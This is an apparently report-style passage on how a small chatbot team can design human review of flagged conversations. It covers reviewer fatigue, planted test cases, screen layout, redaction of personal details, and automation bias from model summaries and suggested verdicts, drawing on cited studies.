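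People sometimes ignore alerts deliberately. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said there was no fatigue at their workplace because the alerts were too poor for anyone to rely on. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people who work with AI check its output more closely when more is at stake. But one participant said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Asking reviewers is therefore not enough to find out whether they have stopped paying attention.

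Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish habit from justified trust. Over seven months, they followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

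Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation, because reviewers with good reason to trust the code would still inspect it just as thoroughly. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens the argument. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved.

A chatbot team can estimate how many real problems its reviewers dismiss by having a colleague reread a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the original decisions. How many are too many depends on how bad a missed problem is compared with an unnecessary second look. Suppose the team considers a missed problem 50 times as bad. If *p* is the chance that a flag is real, passing it on is worthwhile when 50 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 2%. If the colleague finds ten real problems among 200 dismissed flags, or 5%, the reviewers have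 been dismissing flags they should have passed on. If she finds one, most of the dismissals were probably sensible, and the team should work on the detector.

The team can plant conversations with known problems at random points in the queue to find out why reviewers miss real ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar test for people who approve the actions of AI agents. Tiredness is a likely cause if reviewers miss more planted cases late in the day, and low expectations are a likely cause if they miss more in weeks when the queue contains few real problems. The team can test for distrust by labeling similar cases as coming from different detectors and checking whether reviewers miss more of those attributed to the detector that is usually wrong.

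To distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one, a test needs about 200 planted cases in each of its two conditions. A team that plants five cases a day would need 80 working days, or about four months.

### Giving reviewers fewer and better flags

**Higher thresholds.** In the example, the stricter threshold raises precision only from 7% to 10% and misses ten more real problems a day. If reviewers read every flag and recognise 70% of the real problems at the lower threshold, they find 28 of 40. To find as many at the stricter threshold, they would have to recognise 28 of 30, or 93%, and such a small gain in precision is unlikely to make them that much more attentive. The second-stage filter passes on 36 real problems, so reviewers would need to recognise only 78% of them.

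Fixing or removing the worst detector is often better than raising every threshold. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital retired the irrelevant ones, and still overrode 86% afterwards. A chatbot team that wants to retire a keyword rule should first check which real problems only that rule caught.

About a quarter of the reminders in the New York study, and a third of the drug warnings, were repeats for the same patient within a year. Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeats, but they did not test whether this makes clinicians respond more to the remaining alerts. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once still accepted about one in eight of its repeats, so software that suppressed every repeat after a dismissal would have hidden reminders they went on to accept. For a chatbot team, merging a user's flags into a case that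 new flags can reopen is safer than suppressing repeats.

Another approach is to sort alerts into severity tiers, interrupting people only for the gravest and leaving the others for later. *Integrating clinical decision support systems*, a review of medication safety, reports that single-site studies have shown such tiers to be feasible. Their feasibility is weak evidence that they would help reviewers catch more.

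Tiers can also make the rare-target effect worse. Suppose the team splits its 136 filtered flags into an urgent queue of 40, with 24 real problems, and a second queue of 96, with 12. Precision is 60% in the urgent queue but 12.5% in the second, so reviewers may read the second queue expecting to find little. Any serious case that the software put there by mistake would wait longer and get a less careful reading. The team should therefore plant some of its test cases in the second queue.

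Showing reviewers how often a detector's past flags were real seems fair and fits the security analysts' need for alarms they can interpret, but it may also lead reviewers to miss more real cases. There seems to be no trial of its effect on misses. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding has been useful. A reviewer who sees that 3% of a detector's flags were real may read the next one just closely enough to dismiss it.

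The record is also misleading when it covers only a few flags. A detector with no real problems among its last 40 flags could still have a precision of 7%, the same as the unfiltered queue. The record is more useful to the people who maintain the detectors. Reviewers should probably see it only after making their own decision, if at all.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating code reviewers. Neither group tested rotation. The decline in Anthropic's test makes it plausible that shorter sessions would help, but nobody in that test took a break and then tried again.

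Breaks also reduce reading time. If each reviewer rests for ten minutes in every hour, three reviewers read 250 flags a day instead of 300. With the unfiltered queue, which already has a backlog, they would leave another three or four real problems unread each day. To make up for that, they would have to recognise a fifth more of the problems they do read. With the filtered queue, a small team should take the breaks, because it has time for them without leaving more flags unread.

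A forced pause before each decision is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several remedies that failed in image searches. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at did not help either.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also led people to report more targets that were not there. In chat review, a false report could mean banning a harmless user or sending a worried message to someone's family.

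Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, and the students also did 50 extra trials with feedback. They found more of the rare targets whether the extra trials came in one burst or were scattered throughout, and false alarms did not increase. In a later version with a harder search, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%. The extra trials appear to help more by making targets seem common than by giving feedback.

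Results from more realistic studies are mixed. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled blood cells on a commercial platform. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous, and a third of the images were test items on which people received feedback. When half of those test items were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners per image achieved.

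Planted cases also take time to read. To raise the share of real problems in the filtered queue from 26% to 50%, the team would have to add 64 planted cases a day to the 136 flags. Three reviewers could manage that, but they would read almost three times as many disturbing conversations. The unfiltered queue would need 460 planted cases a day, which is impractical. The team could manage a few a day and also use them as *gold items* to measure accuracy, but nobody knows whether so few would change what reviewers expect.

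The choice of planted cases also matters. Becker and colleagues had students search for both Ts and Os but planted only one of the two letters, and the students became no better at finding the other. If the same holds for text, a team that plants only conversations about suicide should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing planned attacks.

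## The screen on which one conversation is read

Even an alert reviewer can misjudge a conversation if she sees only the flagged message, or has to search for it among 200 others. The screen's layout also determines how much of the user's private life she sees. There is little research on screens for reviewing chatbot conversations, so a small team has to borrow ideas from social media moderation, video labelling and tools for studying AI systems.

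### Where the reader lands

A plain transcript opens at the first message, which may be hours of chat away from the flag. Two programs that researchers use to study AI transcripts solve this with links. In Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs, a reader who opens a result sees a model's explanation with the IDs of the messages it refers to, and clicking an ID opens that message (Meridian Labs, *Workflow*). *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Transluce's program, Docent, shows a summary in blocks, each of which opens the matching place in the transcript.

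*GAZE* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for reviewing long videos that leaves the reviewer even less to search for. It takes her to the next flag in order of priority and shows the flag's type, start and end times, and supporting evidence, such as video frames or a stretch of the transcript.

A third layout comes from *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give their AI products. The screen has three panels: a list of prompts on the left, the full text in the centre with a highlight colour for each category, and a card on the right for each passage that a model has proposed. Readers can also select and add a passage the model missed. A chatbot team should copy this feature, because it can use each missed message that a reviewer marks to improve its detector.

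A chat screen should open at the flagged message, with a few earlier messages visible above it. A border and the category name can mark the message, and a keyboard shortcut can take the reviewer to the next flag in the same case.

This doesn't work if no single message caused the flag. A detector that processes the whole conversation might flag the fired man for the combination of his complaints and his question about the car park. The team should instruct the model to list the messages it relied on, so that the screen can mark all of them. The model's explanation may sway the reviewer if she sees it before forming her own view, so whether to show it that early is a separate question.

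### How context changes a judgement

Several studies have measured how people's judgements of a message change when they can see what came before it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of online workers judge comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), which reviews this research, reports that 5% of the 250 labels (only about a dozen) changed, mostly from harmless to toxic.

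*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) found a larger effect in the opposite direction. Workers judged about 8,000 tweets, each shown once alone and once with all the preceding messages in the thread. The share they called abusive was 18% without context and 10% with it. Without context, workers seem to have relied heavily on swear words. The correlation between profanity and being labelled abusive was 0.77 for tweets shown alone, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.39 for tweets shown in context.

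The two studies used different websites and showed different amounts of context, so it is hard to tell why their results conflict. Neither shows that the new labels were more accurate, only that they were different. Both studies also deal with insults, whereas a chatbot team worries more about suicide, violence and fraud. But context could plausibly change a chat reviewer's mind in both directions. A murder threat looks harmless if the previous message asks for help writing a chapter of a book, while the fired man's question looks alarming when read with his complaints.

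Context can also be falsely reassuring. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) found that most label corrections went from toxic to non-toxic, and attributes this to the mainly positive or neutral tone of the surrounding conversation. A chatbot's replies are nearly always polite, even when the user is in serious trouble, so a reviewer who reads ten friendly replies around a worrying message may take it less seriously than they should.

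People do not always use the extra context they are shown. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers who got more of the preceding comments tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers dealt with this by also asking whether the preceding comment was less, more or equally toxic. For *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), people rated 10,000 posts with or without the previous post. The paper also warns that the more context a study includes, the harder it is to ensure that raters consider it.

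A chat screen could ask whether the earlier messages make the flagged one more worrying, less worrying or neither. Answering takes one click, and a reviewer who hasn't read the earlier messages at least has to notice that she is guessing. Trained staff may be more conscientious than online workers, but a reviewer with 100 conversations to get through has similar reasons to skip the earlier messages.

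### Reading everything, a window or both ends

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more transcripts. They add that reading the turns around a particular moment, for example five before and five after, can be more helpful than reading the entire transcript. This is practical advice for researchers exploring data, and no experiment compares the three methods. Skipping the middle of a transcript is riskier for a reviewer than for a researcher, because the reviewer may miss a person in danger rather than a pattern in the data.

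The table estimates how long each method takes for a conversation of 200 messages, assuming that the average message has 100 words and a reviewer reads 250 words a minute. The last row combines the first three messages, the flagged message with five on either side, and the last five.

| What the reviewer reads | Messages | Minutes | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 80 | Details, because she gets tired |
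| Window around the flag | 11 | 4.4 | A story set up at the start, or what the user said later |
| First five and last five | 10 | 4 | The flagged message itself |
| Start, window and end | 19 | 7.6 | A slow change in the middle |

The start of a conversation is worth reading because users often explain there what they want, such as a crime novel or a role-play. The end matters because the situation may have changed since the flagged message. The user may have written that her sister is on the way, or said goodbye and stopped answering.

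The combination is probably the best default for a team with a second-stage filter, because the filter gives reviewers time to read more context. With 136 flags a day, each of the three reviewers gets about 45 conversations. Even with a ten-minute break every hour, she has almost nine minutes for each, which leaves about a minute for the decision. With 100 conversations a day from the unfiltered queue, she has less than five minutes for each and only has time to read the window.

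Whatever the default window shows, a reviewer should read the whole conversation before permanently banning an account, and before making a referral if the danger leaves time. She should also read beyond the window when the flag came from a detector that covers the whole conversation, since the window may contain nothing unusual.

At the same speed, reading Brooks's million-word conversation with ChatGPT would take 67 hours. For a conversation that long, the reviewer could read ten messages from each day, in order. That would show a gradual loss of touch with reality better than any single window of messages, because each stretch might seem only slightly odder than the one before.

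A team can check whether its default view leaves out too much. One reviewer judges 100 closed cases from the default view, a colleague judges the same cases from the full conversations, and the two discuss every disagreement. If most of these conversations have about 30 messages, reading them in full takes around 20 hours and reading the default views takes up to 13. The sample needs some cases that turned out to be real problems, or the test will mostly measure agreement about harmless chats.

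### The user's history

Reddit's moderation queue has panels that can show the surrounding conversation, the user's history and earlier decisions by moderators. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how moderators use the queue, found that many still leave it to look for this information elsewhere. The study suggests that they may not know about the panels, may not trust them, or may do their careful reading in another version of the site.

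*Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) also reports that moderators want the queue to show more of an author's history. This is good evidence of demand, but it does not show that seeing the history improves their decisions. A record of past offences might help a reviewer recognise a pattern, but it might also lead her to read an ambiguous joke as a threat.

The review console in Coop, ROOST's free review program, shows the flagged item with detector scores, related reports, and the user's past submissions and reputation score. A small chatbot team should probably leave out the reputation score, because it gives the reviewer a verdict on the user without the reasons for it. A line such as "flagged three times since June, twice dismissed as fiction" is more useful, and she can open the earlier cases if they seem relevant.

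ROOST explains that reviewers using Coop see the context an operator has defined, which the operator's own software sends with each item. If that software sends only the flagged message, reviewers won't see the rest of the conversation. For most small teams, deciding what to send will matter more than how the screen is laid out.

### Policy text, decision buttons and "not sure"

A reviewer who has to open a separate document to check a rule will often rely on memory instead. The screen can show the policy paragraph that covers the flagged category, ideally with one example that breaks the rule and one that doesn't. It should also link to the rest of the policy, since the detector may have assigned the wrong category.

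Coop offers reviewers only the actions that the relevant policies allow. In GAZE, reviewers fill in a questionnaire, with yes-or-no questions on topics such as personal information, minors and nudity, and space for comments. A questionnaire makes reviewers consider problems that the detector did not flag, but it takes longer. For chat, one extra question may be enough: "Is anything else in this conversation worrying?"

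In GAZE, a reviewer can accept the suggested action, adjust it, or override it and give a justification. The AISPA platform has buttons to accept, reject or modify a suggestion. Both sets of buttons are for responding to an answer that software has already suggested. A chat screen without suggestions needs buttons for outcomes, such as dismiss, warn, ban and escalate.

Every decision should take the reviewer roughly the same effort to record. If dismissing a flag takes one key and escalating it takes a form with eight fields, a tired reviewer has a reason to dismiss. The team can ask for a short reason in both cases and leave the longer form to whoever handles the escalation. Keyboard shortcuts save time but make slips easier, so the software should wait a few minutes before it carries out a ban, so that the reviewer can cancel it. It should not delay an urgent escalation.

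A reviewer's reason is more useful if it points to evidence. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* shows how people can label transcripts in Docent and include citations in an explanation field. If a reviewer links her reason to messages 41 and 44, a colleague who later handles the user's appeal does not have to read the whole conversation.

Reviewers also need a button for "not sure". Without one, they have to guess, and nobody reading the record can tell a guess from a confident decision. GAZE lets reviewers send ambiguous items to a second pass. In the example, if reviewers are unsure about one in ten of their 136 daily flags, a second person has to read 14 conversations, which takes less than two hours at eight minutes each. Each uncertain case should go straight to a named colleague, because the cases that most need attention may wait longest if they return to the bottom of the queue.

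### What testing the tools have had

Of these five designs, only GAZE has a measurement of how much time its screen saves. Reviewers of videos lasting one to eight hours needed about 30% less time than the videos' full running time. With 15-minute clips they saved nothing, because false flags and pauses caused by the models took up as much time as reviewers gained. Krishna and colleagues work for Centific, the company behind the system.

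| Tool | What people review with it | How they reach the relevant part | Evidence about the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coop | Flagged content from online platforms | Choose a queue and open an item | Description only |
| Inspect Scout | Transcripts of AI systems | Click a message ID | Description, with some input from outside evaluators |
| Docent | Transcripts of AI agents | Click a summary block or an ID | Description, with examples of its makers' own use |
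| GAZE | Videos | Land on the next flag | Time saved on long videos, none on short clips |
| AISPA platform | System prompts | Choose a prompt and work through cards | Six annotators used it, with no comparison of layouts |

The GAZE result may not carry over to chat. A video has a fixed running time, but a reader can already skim a transcript, so jumping from flag to flag may save less time. The difference between long and short videos is still relevant, because a conversation of six messages fits on one screen and jumping around it would only get in the way.

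The American standards agency NIST says it has advised Scout's developers on the design of features, which is the closest thing to a user test of Scout. Such advice can make a tool more pleasant to use, but it does not measure whether readers miss fewer problems. The six AISPA annotators agreed 93% of the time on 20 sample passages, but they had all trained on the same guidelines, so their agreement can't be attributed to the three panels.

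Meng and colleagues used Docent to examine transcripts and discovered that missing software had caused an AI model to fail some cybersecurity tasks. After they installed the missing packages and fixed other faults in the setup, the model's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. They were a small group, but they had built the tool and knew how to use it. Docent and Scout are good sources of ideas for a chatbot team, but Coop is a better starting point for the screen itself because it already has queues, decisions and appeals.

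### Personal details and redaction

Every addition to the screen so far has shown the reviewer more of the user's private life, and it is easy to show too much. In OpenAI's Project Lily, the contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read a prompt. But the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

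Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes a panel above the prompt that shows contractors a summary of the user's "memories". The summary can reveal earlier uses of the chatbot and hint at the user's location. A grader can usually judge an answer without knowing either, but a safety reviewer may need the location to call the right police force. The panel can therefore be justified for safety review even if it is intrusive for grading.

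Software can remove many personal details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, finds eight types of personal detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, and replaces each detail with a label for its type. OpenAI reports that the model found 98% of the personal details in a standard test.

That still leaves personal details exposed in many conversations. If a conversation contains 20 of them and the filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each one, it has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of catching them all, so about one such conversation in three would show at least one detail. In practice the misses will cluster, because a filter that misses a name once may miss it every time it appears.

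The misses probably won't affect all users equally. OpenAI (2026) warns in the model card that the filter can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and that it may perform worse on non-English text. The filter also detects only the kinds of detail it was trained to find, so it may miss a user who identifies herself without giving a name, for example by saying she is the only female fire chief in a small town.

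Redacting too much is also a problem because, according to the model card, it can remove context that reviewers need. OpenAI's example is an email in which the sender and the recipient are both replaced with "private person". With the same masking, a reviewer reading a chat about a violent husband and a worried brother would not know which of them is coming to the house. The example also masks the date of a product launch. If the date on which a user plans to kill himself were masked, the reviewer could not tell how urgent the case was.

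A chatbot team can avoid both problems by changing the labels. It can call each person "Person A" or "Person B" throughout the case and replace a date with a relative one, such as "in three days". It can leave ages and family relationships visible, because they often affect the decision and seldom identify anyone on their own. The team should test these settings on old conversations in every language its users write before relying on the filter.

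### Revealing more on request

Masking is easier to accept if the reviewer can undo it. The screen can start with masked text and let her reveal a name, an address or the user's other conversations after she picks a reason, such as "possible danger today" or "preparing a referral", from a short list. In an emergency, such as when a user describes an overdose, she should be able to reveal the information first and give the reason afterwards.

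*HateBuffer* (2025) presents a similar screen for people who moderate hate speech in Korean. To protect moderators' wellbeing, it hides which group a comment attacks and softens the wording until the moderator asks for the original. The study compared this screen with an unaltered one and with two others that each made only one of the changes and had no button to reveal the original. A chatbot team could run the same kind of comparison to find out whether masking names leads reviewers to miss real problems.

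Asking reviewers why they unmasked a conversation only helps if somebody checks their reasons. A colleague can check them all in a few minutes if reviewers unmask four conversations a day. If the number is 100, either the masks hide too much or reviewers are unmasking conversations out of habit.

Role-based access, which ROOST lists among Coop's features, gives each person only the views their work requires. A contractor might see masked text, a senior reviewer might be able to reveal identities, and the engineer who maintains the detector might see only scores and decisions. In a team of three, one person may have all these roles. It is then better to attach permissions to the task, so that the same person sees masked text while tuning the detector and can reveal names only inside an open case.

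Coop logs every decision but may not log every viewing, so someone could look up a former partner's conversations and close them without leaving a record. A team should check whether its tool records each time a person opens or unmasks a conversation, and add this if it doesn't. It should also restrict copying. Scout has a command that copies a full transcript, and Meridian Labs suggests pasting it into a chat with a language model to ask questions about it. That is convenient for studying an AI system's test runs, but doing it with a user's conversation would put private text where the access log can't track who reads it.

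### How much a reviewer should see

Privacy can be a reason to show a reviewer more of a conversation. If she sees only a threat and not the request for a crime novel before it, she may ban the user or call the police to his home, which would be a much greater intrusion than reading three more messages. But most flags are false, so most of the people whose conversations reviewers read have done nothing that calls for action.

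It is therefore sensible to show the reviewer more in stages. She starts with the masked conversation, in the shortened view if it is long, and a one-line history of earlier flags. If she can't decide, she opens the full conversation. She opens the user's other conversations or identity only if she still suspects a serious problem, and she gives a reason. Reviewers would then not see the names or other chats of most users in the filtered queue.

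A reviewer may wrongly dismiss a case at the first stage because the worrying part is in another conversation. When a flag depends on an account's history, the screen should therefore open with the relevant messages from each conversation. A charity whose users don't log in has no history to show, so its reviewers have to decide from one conversation and should be more willing to mark a case "not sure".

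Masking identifying details also doesn't remove the duty to tell users that people may read their chats. Constantin cites a 2025 judgment of the European Union's Court of Justice, which held that an organisation must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient could not work out who they are. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human review, the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. A small operator can put one sentence above the box where users type: "Our staff may read this conversation if our software flags a risk of harm." Some users will then write less freely, and a few may not write at all.

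## Machine-written summaries and suggested verdicts

Even with a well-built screen, the reviewer has to work out what a conversation means. A model can help, because it has often processed the whole conversation before she opens it. But if the model has misinterpreted the conversation, its summary or suggested verdict may mislead her.

### Five kinds of help

The table shows what a model might add to the conversation of the fired man who asked when his old firm's car park empties.

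| Help | Example | What it saves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages | Marks on two complaints and the car park question | Searching | The reviewer skips an unmarked message about ammunition |
| Summary | "User lost his job and wants to collect his tools" | Most of the reading | A guess about his motive looks like a fact |
| Reason for the flag | "Anger at a manager, then a question about when the site is empty" | Working out why the flag exists | A fluent reason makes a weak flag look strong |
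| Confidence score | "85%" | Deciding how closely to read | She takes a high score as permission to stop reading |
| Suggested verdict | "Dismiss" | Making the decision | She accepts it unchecked |

The last column gives examples of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not point out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so figures from other kinds of work are only a rough guide to chat review.

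### When the model is wrong

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share for very experienced radiologists fell less, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

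Chat reviewers may find a wrong verdict easier to notice, since anyone can read a chat, but much depends on the type of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of typing errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions they had been given. Mistakes in difficult chat verdicts are more like the second type, because spotting them means applying a policy to an ambiguous message.

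Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, and they accepted more wrong figures than the other half. Asking reviewers to justify every override, as the video review system GAZE does, may similarly discourage them from disagreeing with the model. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions. Showing new reviewers a few of the model's mistakes may therefore not keep them careful for long.

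The evidence closest to safety review comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. On questions the model got wrong, a majority vote of three unassisted people was right 36.7% of the time. When people saw the model's three best answers in random order, this fell to 20.6%. A second method, in which the model split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect. The researchers call these comparisons observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

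This loss barely shows in overall accuracy. With the three answers on screen, people were 7.3 percentage points more accurate when the model was right and 16.1 points less accurate when it was wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, the help raises overall accuracy when 7.3 × *a* is greater than 16.1 × (1 − *a*), or when *a* is above 69%. The model in this comparison was right 65% of the time, so people's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. A better model would have raised overall accuracy, but people would still have corrected fewer of its mistakes, and correcting them is the main reason to have a reviewer.

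Suggested verdicts also distort the team's measurements. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model looked far more accurate when scored against those labels than against labels from unassisted people. A chatbot team that tests its second-stage filter against past decisions should therefore use only decisions that reviewers made without seeing the filter's verdict.

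### Highlights and reasons

The best evidence on highlights comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), which tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no help, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags that marked the relevant words and explained their role, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

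The general rule saved no time. Most moderators looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds, without a measurable change in accuracy. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags.

The time this would save in chat review is hard to estimate. If the three reviewers saved 1.34 seconds on each of their 136 daily flags, they would save three minutes a day in total. If they instead saved 7.4% of the nine minutes they can spend on each conversation, they would save an hour and a half. The larger figure is plausible for long conversations, where finding the relevant lines takes much of the time.

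The explanations were also better than a model would have produced at the time. Calabrese and colleagues took them from a dataset of human annotations because the best available model scored only 53% on a standard measure of accuracy. They deliberately made one explanation in ten wrong, and the moderators' accuracy on those posts did not fall measurably. But these moderators knew their policy well and could see the whole post at a glance. A reviewer who reads only the highlights in a 200-message conversation won't see what the model overlooked.

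A useful reason for a flag is specific and points to the text. With a reason like "Says goodbye to her sister in message 41 and gives away her cat in message 44", the reviewer can find the messages and check them in seconds. "Possible self-harm" adds little to what the reviewer already knows from the name of the queue.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a model's work to show people. They built a model at Google DeepMind that checks sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. The model searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence score. They then ran ten experiments with about 72 people in each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the model's output.

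They measured the effect on 280 sentences the model was unsure about. Only showing people the search results and quotations, without the reasoning or the verdict, clearly improved their accuracy. When the model's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

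People who saw both the reasoning and the verdict did even better where the model was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted people where it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. People who saw the verdict with only a confidence score also did worse where the model was wrong. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers neither helped nor harmed them.

In a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A chatbot team should therefore repeat any test of its screen once reviewers have some experience.

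Quotations may help less in chat review than they did in the fact-checking experiment. There, they came from outside sources that people would otherwise have had to find themselves. In chat review, most of the evidence is already in the conversation, so quoting it saves searching but adds no new knowledge. A team could compare the options on its own closed cases, using a design like the one in *ComplLLM* (2026). Participants in that study judged 28 conversations between people and a chatbot, some without help, some with a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation, and some with only a verdict.

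### Summaries in place of transcripts

A summary could save more time than any other kind of help. A 200-word summary takes less than a minute to read, compared with 80 minutes for a 200-message conversation. No experiment seems to have tested whether people who review summaries catch as many real problems as people who review full conversations.

A summary can leave out the decisive line. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital where a model's summaries lose information whenever the input exceeds a certain length. Each department sees only a few omissions, and the pattern becomes clear only when somebody combines the reports. A chatbot team could have the same problem, since it most wants summaries of its longest conversations. If summaries omitted the decisive line in 5% of the 36 real problems in the filtered queue, reviewers would miss almost two cases a day and have no reason to suspect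 it.

A summary can also contain a verdict that nobody notices. For example, "The user asks for help with a thriller" assumes that a threat in the conversation is fiction, and a reviewer who reads only the summary can't check that assumption. The team can reduce this problem by instructing the model to list quotations in order, with message numbers, and to leave out motives. The result is longer and less pleasant to read, but it is closer to the evidence that helped people in the DeepMind experiments.

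Summaries are most useful as a table of contents. A reviewer who opens a million-word conversation like Allan Brooks's can use one to choose which days to read in full. She should not dismiss a case from a summary alone, and certainly not ban anyone. Her team can check what its summaries miss the way it tests shortened views, by having one reviewer judge closed cases from the summaries and a colleague judge the same cases from the transcripts.

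### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

A team that wants to show verdicts can choose when to show them. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) contrasts an AI-first order, in which people see the recommendation and decide whether to accept it, with a human-first order, in which they make a provisional decision first. Earlier research found that people are faster and more confident in the AI-first order, but rely less on wrong recommendations in the human-first order.

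In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start, while others decided first. Those who saw it from the start reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for the others. Deciding first took no extra time on average, but individual speeds varied too much for such a small study to settle the question.

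The AI-first group was slightly more accurate overall (91% against 90%) because the AI outperformed both groups. On the findings with the most reliable answers, the AI-first group did better where the AI was right (96% against 94%) and worse where it was wrong (62% against 66%). For findings that needed immediate care, the order made little difference to how often the radiologists agreed with the AI's flags. They may have examined those findings more carefully, and chat reviewers might do the same with a possible suicide.

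People who decided before seeing the AI's judgement hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, and those 70 were about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. Showing a reviewer the AI's verdict after she has decided may therefore do little to change her decision, even when the verdict is right.

It is better to hide the model's verdict from the reviewer and have the software compare it with her decision. If she dismisses a case that the model would escalate, the case goes to a colleague, who sees neither opinion. If this happens with one flag in ten, the second readings take about two hours a day. If the second reader is another model, it should not be given either opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence.

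Recording the first decision also lets the team measure automation bias. A review cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) proposes counting how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong machine output. The team can do this for a few weeks by showing reviewers the machine's verdict after their first decision and letting them change their answer. The trial should include some busy days, because findings are mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines.

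*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which the reviewers saw no suggested verdict. The study covered conversations between two AI agents, such as a customer and a hotel, in which one agent sometimes abandoned its role and began to talk like the other. To check a language model's classifications of these conversations, AI researchers read 150 of them in full. They agreed with the model 91.1% of the time. Of the conversations the model had marked as containing the fault, 86.7% did contain it, and the model had found 95.1% of the faults in the sample.

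The readers did not see the model's answers, but they worked from the same written instructions as the model, so the check was not fully independent. The recall figure also depends on the sample, about half of which came from conversations the model had marked. The figures imply that the model missed a fault in roughly 4.5% of the conversations it cleared. If a model with the same error rates cleared 100 conversations for each one it marked, it would miss about five faults for every one it found. A small team can use the same blind reading, but it has to allow for the actual proportions of marked and cleared conversations when it calculates recall.

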